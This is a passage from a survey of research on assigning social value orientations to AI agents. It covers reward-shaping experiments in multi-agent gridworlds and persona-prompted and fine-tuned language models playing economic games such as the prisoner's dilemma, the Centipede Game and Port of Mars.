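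Ann and Ben each keep a share *s* of their own points and give the rest to the other. If Ben cooperates, Ann ends up with 3 points by cooperating and 5*s* by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good for her when *s* is at most 3/5. If he defects, she gets 5(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so *s* can be at most 4/5. Both conditions hold if each player keeps 60% and gives away 40%. The ratio of 40 to 60 is again 2/3, but here the players actually transfer the points.

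The two measures differ in a Stag Hunt. In Willis and colleagues' example, each player gets 4 points if both hunt and 1 if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the forager gets 3. The selfishness level is 0, but the players must give each other a third of their points before hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does.

Equal sharing can also make players give up more of their rewards than necessary. Suppose each of three players can keep 1 point or give away 3. With equal sharing, each player can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards, whether the 3 points are split between the other two or all go to the next player in a circle. But a player in the circle needs to influence only the one person whose choice affects them. If each player transfers rewards to that person alone, each can keep 3/4. With ten players in a circle, equal sharing would leave each with only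 1/4, while the targeted transfer would still leave 3/4. Reward mixing that averages over everyone has the same weakness in games where agents mostly affect their neighbours.

These calculations need a payoff table, which gridworlds like Cleanup don't have. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a way to estimate the self-interest level by training agents instead, starting with agents that learn only from their own rewards. The paper applies this method to three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments.

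### One target or thirty

Giving every agent the same value may not be the best choice. In their 2020 experiments with target angles, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and HarvestPatch. They drew five agents at random for each 1,000-step round, so each agent kept meeting different partners.

For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every agent at 0 degrees, four at 45 and four at 90. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's target from a normal distribution. They used five averages and four standard deviations, from 5.6 to 11.3 degrees, and trained four populations for each combination. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

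| Target angles | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
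| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The totals probably cover all 30 agents, since otherwise they would not fit the medians in the same paper. If so, the best Cleanup result is about 65 points per agent.

Uniform altruists earned the highest total in HarvestPatch, but a few agents got most of it. An agent with a target of 90 degrees meets it only by getting nothing while others get something, and the 30 agents can't all do that at once. Most ended up supporting a small number that specialised in eating the apples. In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75 degrees earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more evenly.

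McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their design makes this hard to establish because 45 degrees is the only average they tested with both mixed and uniform populations. At that average, the mixed populations earned 98 points more in HarvestPatch. This gap is small relative to the standard deviation of the mixed populations' totals, which was 236, and it could easily be chance. In Cleanup, both kinds of population earned almost nothing, and the uniform ones were more equal.

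In Cleanup, a mixed population averaging 75 degrees did much better than a uniform one at 90 degrees, though the two differed in both average and spread. A uniform population at 75 degrees might have done as well as the mixed one, but the experiment didn't include one.

McKee and colleagues chose the penalty weight *w* that gave uniform altruists the highest total reward. This should have favoured the uniform altruists, so the mixed populations' lead over them in Cleanup is more impressive than it looks. But the same *w* may have been wrong for uniform populations at 45 degrees, and choosing it by total reward ignored how unequally the altruists shared that reward.

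The paper also compares median returns, which are less affected than means by a few rich agents. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant. However, each group pools populations with very different average SVO angles. Mixed populations averaging 45 degrees or less earned almost nothing in Cleanup, so nearly all of the 14.4 must come from those averaging 60 and 75 degrees, which have no uniform counterpart.

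The other analysis is more relevant because it looks only at mixed populations and separates the effect of the spread from that of the average. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the average was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, where mixed populations had their largest advantage, the effect was not significant (p = 0.30). The experiments give good evidence for a high average target short of 90 degrees, but only weak evidence that variety helps. Uniform populations at 60 and 75 degrees, each with its own *w*, would give a fairer test of variety.

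The targets changed how agents behaved. McKee and colleagues took one high-earning population per game, with targets averaging 75 degrees, and recorded 100 rounds. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from the others. In Cleanup, those with higher targets removed more waste and more often went to the river while apples were still in view.

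### Practice with different partners

Variety in a population may make it better for training another agent, even if it does not raise the population's earnings. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using the projection formula, which weights the two rewards by the cosine and sine of an angle.

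In one study, four agents trained together, with social value orientations of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, on gridworld versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection, and when two players meet, their mix of tokens determines how they play the underlying payoff table. The four agents learned clearly different mixes, while four selfish agents all learned similar ones. In a five-player game about eating mushrooms, agents with low angles ate red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and orange ones, which destroy red mushrooms and give the eater a small penalty. Agents with high angles ate more of the kinds that reward others.

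The researchers then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as it could against them. Finally, they paired it with partners it had not trained with, including pure cooperators, pure defectors and players that return whatever they receive. The scores below run from about 0 for an agent that moves at random to about 1 for one trained directly on the test partners.

| | Trained against mixed orientations | Trained against selfish agents | Selfish agent without this extra training |
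|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with partners of mixed orientations gave a small advantage in Stag Hunt and no notable advantage in the other games. The scores are averages over three training runs, with no margins of error. When the training partners also included earlier versions of the same agents, scores in the mushroom game rose to 0.764 with mixed orientations and 0.846 with selfish ones.

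In Stag Hunt, the agent trained against mixed partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the agent trained against selfish partners always defected. In Chicken, the agent trained against mixed partners learned to do the opposite of what its partner did, which is the right response in that game. It still scored lower than the agent trained against selfish partners, mainly because many test partners defected often but not always, and it gave way to them less than it should have.

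In the prisoner's dilemma, every new agent learned to defect on everyone. The payoffs are the same as Ann and Ben's, for which the thresholds under projection are 14 and 34 degrees. Agents at −15 and 0 degrees are below both thresholds and should always defect, while agents at 60 and 75 degrees are above both and should always cooperate. Madhushani and colleagues found that they did. Defecting is the best reply to either kind of partner. No angle would have changed this in a single round, because an agent between the thresholds cooperates only with defectors. A selfish learner has a reason to cooperate only if some partners return cooperation, and none of the four orientations produced such a partner.

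### Letting a search find the preference

A designer can choose a goal and let a search find the preference that serves it, instead of choosing a formula and a value. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) did this for Cleanup and Harvest with a population of 50 agents, five in each game.

Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a neural network with two hidden units. Its inputs were traces of the recent rewards of all five players, so it could represent something like inequity aversion, concern for others or envy. While the agents learned to play in the ordinary way, an evolutionary algorithm changed the reward networks more slowly, copying those with better results and making small random changes to their parameters.

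The outcome depended on whose results counted and on who played with whom:

| Reward network | Choice of partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's own return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | Same as no network with random partners |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's own return | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high in both games |
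| One for all five players, selected by the group's return | Random | As high as with matched partners |

When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, the networks mostly evolved to reward selfish behavior. An agent whose reward led it to clean the river produced apples for four others, who then did better than it in selection. Matching agents by how cooperative they had recently been fixed this, because agents that cleaned then played with others that cleaned. But this matching had no effect without a reward network.

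Wang and colleagues didn't need to know how cooperative each agent was when they used a shared network. They gave the same network to five agents with separately learned policies, and judged the network by the group's combined return and each policy by its own agent's return. The groups did as well as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, whose parameters were set by hand.

The search also found different preferences for the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights shrank almost to zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that treating others' rewards as rewarding was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from overeating. This fits the earlier finding that aversion to being ahead helped in Cleanup and aversion to being behind helped in Harvest. A preference found by search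 may therefore be no easier to carry over to a new game than one chosen by hand. The designer also still has to choose what the search optimizes, which here is the group's return.

### Who would choose a prosocial agent?

A company that runs its own fleet of robots would want a high return for the group and could give every robot the same reward. This may not work when agents have different owners. Willis and colleagues point out that a self-interested party may have no good reason to adopt an intrinsic reward that helps others.

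Economists call a similar choice strategic delegation. An owner can sometimes gain by appointing an agent whose goals differ from the owner's, because others react to the agent's goals. For example, a firm might pay its manager partly for sales so that rivals expect tough competition and produce less. This works only if the rivals know how the manager is paid.

Suppose Ann and Ben are now agents, each with an owner who cares only about that agent's points. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, Ann's generosity doesn't help her owner, even if Ben can see it. If she puts a weight above 1/4 on Ben's points, she cooperates with a defector, so a selfish Ben defects and she gets 0 points instead of 1.

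The answer changes if mutual cooperation gives each agent 4.5 instead of 3, as in one of the cases that Salahshour and Couzin simulated. An agent with a weight of 0.2 then cooperates with a cooperator and defects on a defector. If both owners choose 0.2 and the agents can see each other's weights, the agents can cooperate and get 4.5 each. If Ben's owner switches to a selfish agent, Ann sees this and defects, and Ben gets 1, so neither owner gains by switching.

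If the weights are hidden, the arrangement fails. Ben's owner can switch to a selfish agent without Ann noticing. She still cooperates, and Ben gets 5 instead of 4.5. Ann's owner has the same incentive, and once both have switched, each agent gets 1.

However, making an agent's preferences visible doesn't always favour kindness. In the version of Chicken that Madhushani and colleagues used, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. An agent that puts a weight of −0.5 on its partner's reward defects whatever its partner does. A selfish partner that can see this does best to cooperate, so the spiteful agent's owner gets 5 points. If both owners use spiteful agents, both get 0.

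The same reasoning applies when selection, rather than an owner, sets the preference, a process economists study as the evolution of preferences. Consistent with this, the agents in Wang and colleagues' study became selfish when they met partners at random and cooperative when a reliable signal of past cooperation decided whom they met. That signal was about behaviour, however, since the agents never saw one another's reward networks. Wang and colleagues note that such honest signals are not normally available in games of this kind. In stag hunts, as described earlier, a prosocial agent can benefit its owner even without such a signal.

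Owners who can't show each other their agents' preferences could sign a contract to share rewards instead. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, self-executing code on a blockchain, or programs that inspect one another before they play. Any of these would need a way to enforce the deal and a currency that all parties value equally. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides gain by signing, since they would otherwise both defect. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to sign, since that player would get 4 points by defecting and only 3 under the contract.

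## Assigning an orientation to a language model by prompt

The methods described so far all set an agent's social preference through its training reward. With a language model, a designer can also write the preference into the prompt in ordinary words, without any training. Most researchers use a persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of character to act as. This takes almost no effort, and the same model can act as an altruist in one game and a competitor in the next.

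### Characters for GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe an early experiment in which John Horton had OpenAI's models divide points between themselves and another player. In one choice, the model could keep 600 points and give the other player 300, or keep 500 and give the other player 700. The second option costs the model 100 points and gains the other player 400, so a model would prefer it if it weighted the other's payoff at more than 1/4 of its own. Horton told the model to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. Newer versions of GPT-3 chose accordingly, but the instructions made no difference to older ones.

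Phelps and Russell ran a larger test on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote three descriptions for each of four kinds of character, such as "a selfless philanthropist" for the altruistic kind and "a cunning strategist" for the selfish kind. A control group got a neutral description or none at all. They also made 30 variants of every prompt by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, the labels of the options and the partner's pronoun.

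Each character played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against four scripted partners. One always cooperated and one always defected. The other two played tit for tat, copying the character's previous move, with one opening by cooperating and the other by defecting. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 dollars and mutual defection paid 3, while a lone defector got 7 and the cooperator got nothing. The characters also played a dictator game.

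| Character | Prisoner's dilemma: rounds in which it cooperated | Dictator game: share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The characters ranked in roughly the expected order, most clearly in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard deviation within each group (0.37 to 0.39) was larger than the gap between altruists and competitors.

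Phelps and Russell expected selfish characters to cooperate least and competitive ones slightly more, but found the reverse. This is understandable because a selfish player can gain by cooperating in a repeated game. Against a tit-for-tat partner that opens by cooperating, defecting in all six rounds earns 7 + 5 × 3 = 22 dollars, while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns 5 × 5 + 7 = 32. A competitor who only wants to finish ahead has no reason to prefer the second strategy, because the partner also earns 10 dollars more and the competitor's lead is 7 dollars either way.

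The selfish characters probably did not work this out. Those using the March 2023 version cooperated about as often with the partner that always cooperated as with tit for tat, although they could have exploited the first without penalty. Those using the November version hardly responded to the partner at all. The descriptions also blur the difference between competitive and individualist characters. One of the competitive characters is a trader who "prioritizes personal gain", which is what an individualist does, and every character was told that the object was to earn as much money as possible.

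The altruists were not as unconditional as Phelps and Russell had predicted, either. Those run on the two earlier versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated much less with partners who defected, while those run on the November version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. In a single round with these payoffs, a player must put a weight of at least 2/5 on the partner's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator, and at least 3/4 to cooperate with a defector. The altruists on the earlier versions therefore played like someone with a weight between 2/5 and 3/4, or like someone who returns favours, and the results don't distinguish the two.

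### People's slider answers as a prompt

Prompting a model with an invented character can show that the prompt changes behaviour, but not whether the change resembles real differences between people. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested for this resemblance by giving language models the orientations of actual participants. They contrast their approach with an earlier study by Sakai and colleagues (2026), who measured models' scores on the Big Five personality traits and set each trait to extreme values to see how cooperation changed. Extreme values show the direction of a trait's effect, but a population of extreme characters would not resemble a human sample.

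Saponara and colleagues used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. A shared pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player who stops, or "takes", gets 75% of the pot and the other player gets 25%. If nobody takes in six turns, both players get nothing in the zero-end version and 140 points each in the fair-end version. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 164 people played the zero-end version and 162 played the fair-end version.

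A selfish player who reasons backwards from the end takes at once in both versions. The table shows the weight *a* that a player must place on the other's payoff to pass instead. The last column assumes that the other player will take immediately after a pass.

| Turn | Taker gets | Other player gets | Weight *a* needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 0.56 |
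| 4 | 120 | 40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 180 | 60 | 0.50 in the fair-end game |

On the last turn of the zero-end game, passing costs both players everything, so even an altruist should take.

Saponara and colleagues first tested eight models without assigning them an orientation: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B. At each turn of a game, the researchers told the model that both players had passed so far, asked for a one-letter answer, and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The models did not play against an opponent.

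One kind of prompt made the model a participant choosing what it preferred, and the other made it an expert predicting what a participant would choose. The choice of model affected the results more than the kind of prompt or the version of the game. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took from the third turn on.

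Saponara and colleagues then added orientations to the prompt. They took these from the human participants, whose answers to the SVO Slider Measure formed 56 different profiles. Each prompt listed one profile's choices on the six sets of options, along with the options themselves, the resulting score and the name of the orientation type. In the participant version, they told the model, "you must act accordingly during other tasks". They averaged the model's answers over the 56 profiles, giving more weight to the common ones.

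The measure of fit was the average gap between the models' and humans' probabilities of taking at each turn. In the fair-end game, the average gap was 0.46 without a profile and 0.28 with one. In the zero-end game, it was 0.32 without and 0.24 with. The gap shrank by an average of 36% per model in the fair-end game and 25% in the zero-end game, and by up to 70%.

Higher scores also made the models less likely to take. The next table gives the chance of taking at two angles common in the human sample, calculated from the curves Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models together.

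| Turn | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

Concern for the other player predicts much of this pattern. The models usually take more often as the game goes on and the weight needed to pass rises. In the fair-end game, they take less often on the last turn, when the weight needed to pass falls. In the zero-end game, the prosocial profiles take slightly more often on the last turn, as expected, because passing there hurts both players. The payoffs don't explain the dip on turn 4.

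But the models' choices only loosely match any exact preference. A person who scores about 8 degrees and puts a fixed weight on the other's payoff must have a weight of at most 0.41, so they should always take on the last turn of the fair-end game. The models with this profile did so only 54% of the time.

### How good the fit is

Even after being given profiles, only two of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini, came closer to the human data in the zero-end game than an agent that flips a coin at every turn. In the fair-end game, five did.

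A coin flip does well by this measure because its error is never very large. If 60% of people take at some turn, a coin is off by only 10 points, while a model that always takes is off by 40. The models' choices varied far less than those of people as a group, so anything that made them vary more would tend to reduce the error. Averaging over 56 different prompts does that to some extent, whatever the prompts contain. The downward slopes show that the content of the profiles matters too, but Saponara and colleagues did not compare the profiles with 56 characters unrelated to social preferences, so it is hard to say how much of the 36% comes from the orientation.

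Another weakness of the averaging is that it gives each profile the same weight at every turn. When people play the game, low scorers tend to stop early, so those still playing on turn 5 are more prosocial than the original sample. The method therefore probably overstates how often a mixed population would take late in the game.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the comprehension test that the human participants had taken. Most passed over 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23% of the time. GPT-5.4-Mini still came closest to human play in the fair-end game, with an error of about 0.1. It nearly always failed the question asking how many points a player gets after passing on turn 2 if the other player then takes. A player needs that number to judge the risk of passing, so the model probably did not reach its humanlike answers by weighing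 the payoffs.

The best fit in the zero-end game, from Qwen3.5-27B, also had an error of about 0.1, but it came from the expert prompt, under which the model predicted someone else's move from their questionnaire. This skill is useful for simulating an experiment, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act in its own dealings.

Saponara and colleagues studied one kind of game and switched off the models' reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. Models that work through the payoffs first might follow a profile more exactly or override it.

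### Asking the model for its own orientation

A model's own social preference, if it has one, should show in its answers to the slider when nobody has assigned it an orientation. Saponara and colleagues also tested this elicited orientation. They offered nine options on each of the six items and calculated the distribution of scores from the probabilities of the answers.

One of their two changes to the test was the same switch between participant and expert. Models tended to score higher when predicting a participant's choices than when choosing for themselves. Most shifts were small, but GPT-5.4 went from a self-interested score to a prosocial one. This is weak evidence of instability, because predicting someone else's choices is a different task from choosing for oneself, and a selfish person may well believe that others are generous.

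The other change was to list the nine options in reverse order without changing them. A model with a settled preference would get the same score in either order. On average the scores fell, with clear drops for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano, but GPT-5.4's score rose. The slider scores of these models therefore depend partly on the position of the options.

The elicited scores also did not predict how the models played the Centipede Game without a profile. With only eight models, the test could easily have missed a correlation as weak as the one between orientation and cooperation in people, which is about 0.3.

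Saponara and colleagues conclude that social value orientation can be useful for simulating people even if language models lack stable social preferences. A model only needs to be able to turn a description of someone's preferences into the choices such a person would make. Their results support this, at least for the direction of the effect. A designer should not rely on a model's slider score to predict how it will behave without a profile.

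### Angles in a Martian colony

Other researchers have given the orientation to the model as a number. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, used Port of Mars, a game in which five players run a settlement. The settlement starts with 100 points of health and loses 25 each round, and random events can lower its health further. Each round, a player divides ten blocks of time between restoring the settlement's health, at one point per block, and earning points for themselves. Players can also claim "dirty" cards that earn them points but harm the settlement. If the settlement's health reaches zero, everyone loses.

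Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five characters for nine rounds. Slumbers and colleagues explained social value orientation in the prompt, listed the four types with the slider's boundaries, and assigned the characters angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees.

The settlement survived in 81% of games. The selfish character (−15 degrees) spent about three blocks a round on health, and the altruistic one (60 degrees) spent about seven. Five each would exactly offset the regular loss. The selfish character claimed 60% of the dirty cards it could have, and the altruistic one claimed 20%. They finished with averages of 10 and 4 points, respectively. When Slumbers and colleagues removed the planning meeting at the start of each round, survival fell to 71%.

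The model's written explanations show that it first turned the angle into a type and then worked out what that type would do. In one, the character at −15 degrees reasons that its angle makes it "Competitive", that it therefore puts its own outcomes first, and that it should spend only two blocks.

There is some evidence that persona prompts exaggerate differences between people. In a separate test, Slumbers and colleagues described in the prompt four cultural outlooks that an earlier study had used to sort human players, such as valuing personal achievement or the welfare of the community. All four human groups spent about the same on health, between 47.5 and 52.5 blocks per game, while the model's characters spent between 13 and 34, depending on their outlook. However, the characters' groups ranked in the same order as the human groups in their use of dirty cards.

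### Two meanings of one number

The angles in these prompts don't match the category boundaries listed beside them. Slumbers and colleagues define the angle as a direction on a graph of one's own reward against the average reward of the others, so 60 degrees is a weight of tan 60°, or 1.73, on the others' reward. A person with that weight would score 52.91 on the slider and count as prosocial, but the prompt classes a character at 60 degrees as an altruist. Similarly, −15 degrees is a weight of −0.27. A person with that weight would score −7.82 on the slider and count as an individualist, but the prompt calls the character competitive.

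The mismatch is larger in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws the angles of altruistic characters evenly from 57.15 to 90 degrees and those of competitive characters evenly from −45 to −12.04. The inner limits, 57.15 and −12.04, are the slider's category boundaries, but a person who chooses consistently can only score between −16.26 and 61.39 on the slider. No consistent person could therefore score in about 87% of each range.

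This may not have affected the behaviour much if the model relies mainly on the name of the type, as Gemini's explanation suggests. But it means a character "at 75 degrees" has no counterpart in the human data, so results for such characters should not be read as predictions about people with high slider scores.

### Leaders with an orientation

Faulkner and colleagues gave an orientation only to the agents who led a group. Eight agents shared a stock of up to 100 units, harvested from it in private, and then discussed the result. The remaining stock was multiplied by a random number between 1 and 3, capped at 100. The game lasted six cycles but ended early if the stock ran out. Most of the agents had neutral descriptions. The leader wrote a policy for the group at the start of each cycle. Some groups had the same leader throughout, and others elected one of four candidates every cycle.

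These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged agents to be honest, averaged over ten runs of each type of group:

| Leader | Group's total harvest | Cycles survived | Leader's own harvest per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | |
| Competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 34.7 |
| Individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | |

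When the stock is full and doubles each cycle, each agent can take 6.25 units without shrinking it. Prosocial leaders took somewhat less than that, and competitive ones took more than five times as much. The altruists took less than half, but the stock can't grow beyond 100, so much of what they left was lost to the group.

Faulkner and colleagues emphasise that, across all their models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without a leader and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more and survived 35.5% longer than groups with a fixed leader, but that average includes the competitive fixed leaders, who ruined their groups almost at once. In the table, groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups that held elections, so elections mainly protect a group that doesn't know which kind of leader it would otherwise get. Voters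 usually gave most of their votes to prosocial and altruistic candidates and often none to competitive ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception in some settings, where individualistic candidates rivalled the others, especially when the prompt allowed agents to deceive.

Comparing the groups that elected a leader with the rest also doesn't isolate the effect of elections, because a group with an election contained four characters with an orientation, all of whom harvested, and a group with a fixed leader contained one.

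In Port of Mars, a leader's orientation had the opposite effect. When Slumbers and colleagues made one of the five characters the leader, the settlement survived less often if the leader had a higher angle. They suggest that selfish leaders urged the others to spend more on health. In one game, the leader at −15 degrees told the meeting that "the Port's health comes first" but privately planned to contribute as little as possible. A leader at 60 degrees was already giving so much that it had little more to offer.

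The two games give leaders different powers, which probably explains much of the difference in results. In Port of Mars, a leader could only talk, and the group contained the same five orientations whoever led it. In the shared-resource game, the leader's policy was part of the prompt for every agent's harvest, so one character's orientation could spread to agents that had none. The models also differed, so neither result supports a general rule about selfish leaders.

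Without leaders, groups of neutral GPT-4o agents lasted 1.9 cycles on average, and none reached the end. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the stock in the first cycle in every run. Gemini's settlements, by contrast, survived more often than those of recent human players, and Slumbers and colleagues wondered whether the model was so prosocial by default that selfish personas could not fully override it. Phelps and Russell found that GPT-3.5 without a character played the repeated prisoner's dilemma much as its cooperative characters did, returning cooperation for cooperation, but in the dictator game it gave away less than half as much as they did. The default behavior that a persona prompt modifies therefore varies by model and game, so a designer who moves a prompt to a new model has to measure its effect again.

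## Training a social preference into a language model's weights

A persona prompt only works while it is in front of the model. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new material, changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so its effect doesn't depend on a particular prompt. (These weights are unrelated to the weight on others.)

Researchers can fine-tune a model towards a social preference in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they work out what an agent with that preference would do in many situations and train the model to reproduce those choices. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and researchers reward the ones that serve the preference, much as they did with the agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

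### What happens without a social term

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning without an added social preference. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own points. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, so that a model couldn't simply recall the famous version. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

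In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values the coins more, so the players have to tell each other what they hold. Each sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests total more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their requests. The combined score is highest when the player who values the coins more gets all ten, which is worth 100 points a round, or 50 each on average. If both always request all ten, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

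All the model families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first but stopped as training went on. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other honestly which hand they held, then asked for all the coins anyway. Language models may learn to cooperate from human writing and earlier training, but they seem to lose that tendency after much training to earn points for themselves.

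Piche and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the learning rule so that an agent learns to help its partner when its own recent rounds have gone better than expected and to work against its partner when they have gone worse.

### Training on computed choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues started with a model that had the opposite problem. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment, and hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. Telling it in the prompt to be self-interested, or to be moral, left it highly cooperative in both cases. (These prompts contained no formula, whereas the training examples worked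 through the calculation, so the comparison favours fine-tuning.)

They then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on choices computed from a different utility function:

self-interested utility = own expected payoff

moral utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The second preference comes from the economists Alger and Weibull and captures Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5. Although the other player's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, κ can have effects similar to those of a weight on that payoff. If Ann has to pick one move in her usual game with Ben, she cooperates when κ is at least 1/3 if Ben is certain to defect, and when κ is at least 1/2 if he is certain to cooperate.

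One of the training examples shows how this works. Mutual cooperation pays 81 points each and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. The model is equally likely to move first or second. The example assumes that the other player behaves like the people in the earlier experiment, who cooperated 28% of the time in reply to cooperation and 11% of the time in reply to defection. For the first mover, the two options are therefore worth

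cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

A self-interested player cooperates when moving first. When moving second, it always defects, because defecting earns it 90 instead of 81 or 38 instead of 34, depending on the first player's move.

The moral formula changes one of these choices. The self-interested strategy earns an average of 51.2 points against people and would earn 62 against a copy of itself. Returning cooperation earns slightly less against people, 49.7, but would earn 81 against a copy of itself. With κ at 0.5, the self-interested strategy is worth 56.6 and returning cooperation is worth 65.3, so the moral player returns cooperation but still defects against defectors.

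Lu and colleagues generated 400 such examples for each version, all with different payoffs and with the reasoning written out before the answer. They chose 80% of the examples so that the right answer differed from what an altruistic or inequity-averse player would do.

### Outside the training game

The two models were tested on six new sets of payoffs for the same game, and on two games absent from the training data, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then either returns some of the gains or keeps everything. For the ultimatum game, the table shows how often the second player accepted an unequal split.

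| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training clearly worked for returning cooperation, the choice that most directly separates the two formulas. Other choices matched the formulas poorly. The self-interested version cooperated every time it moved first, but under the probabilities in its own training data, this gives the higher expected payoff in only one of the six test games. Lu and colleagues suspect that they selected too many example games in which cooperating first is the best choice. A self-interested player in the trust game would never return money, yet this version did so more often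 than people did.

Both versions do worse in the ultimatum game. Rejecting an offer of 15 points out of 100 left the player with 10, and neither formula gives any reason to prefer 10 points to 15. People accepted this offer 81% of the time, the moral version 2% of the time, and the self-interested version never. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their moral version always proposed an equal split.

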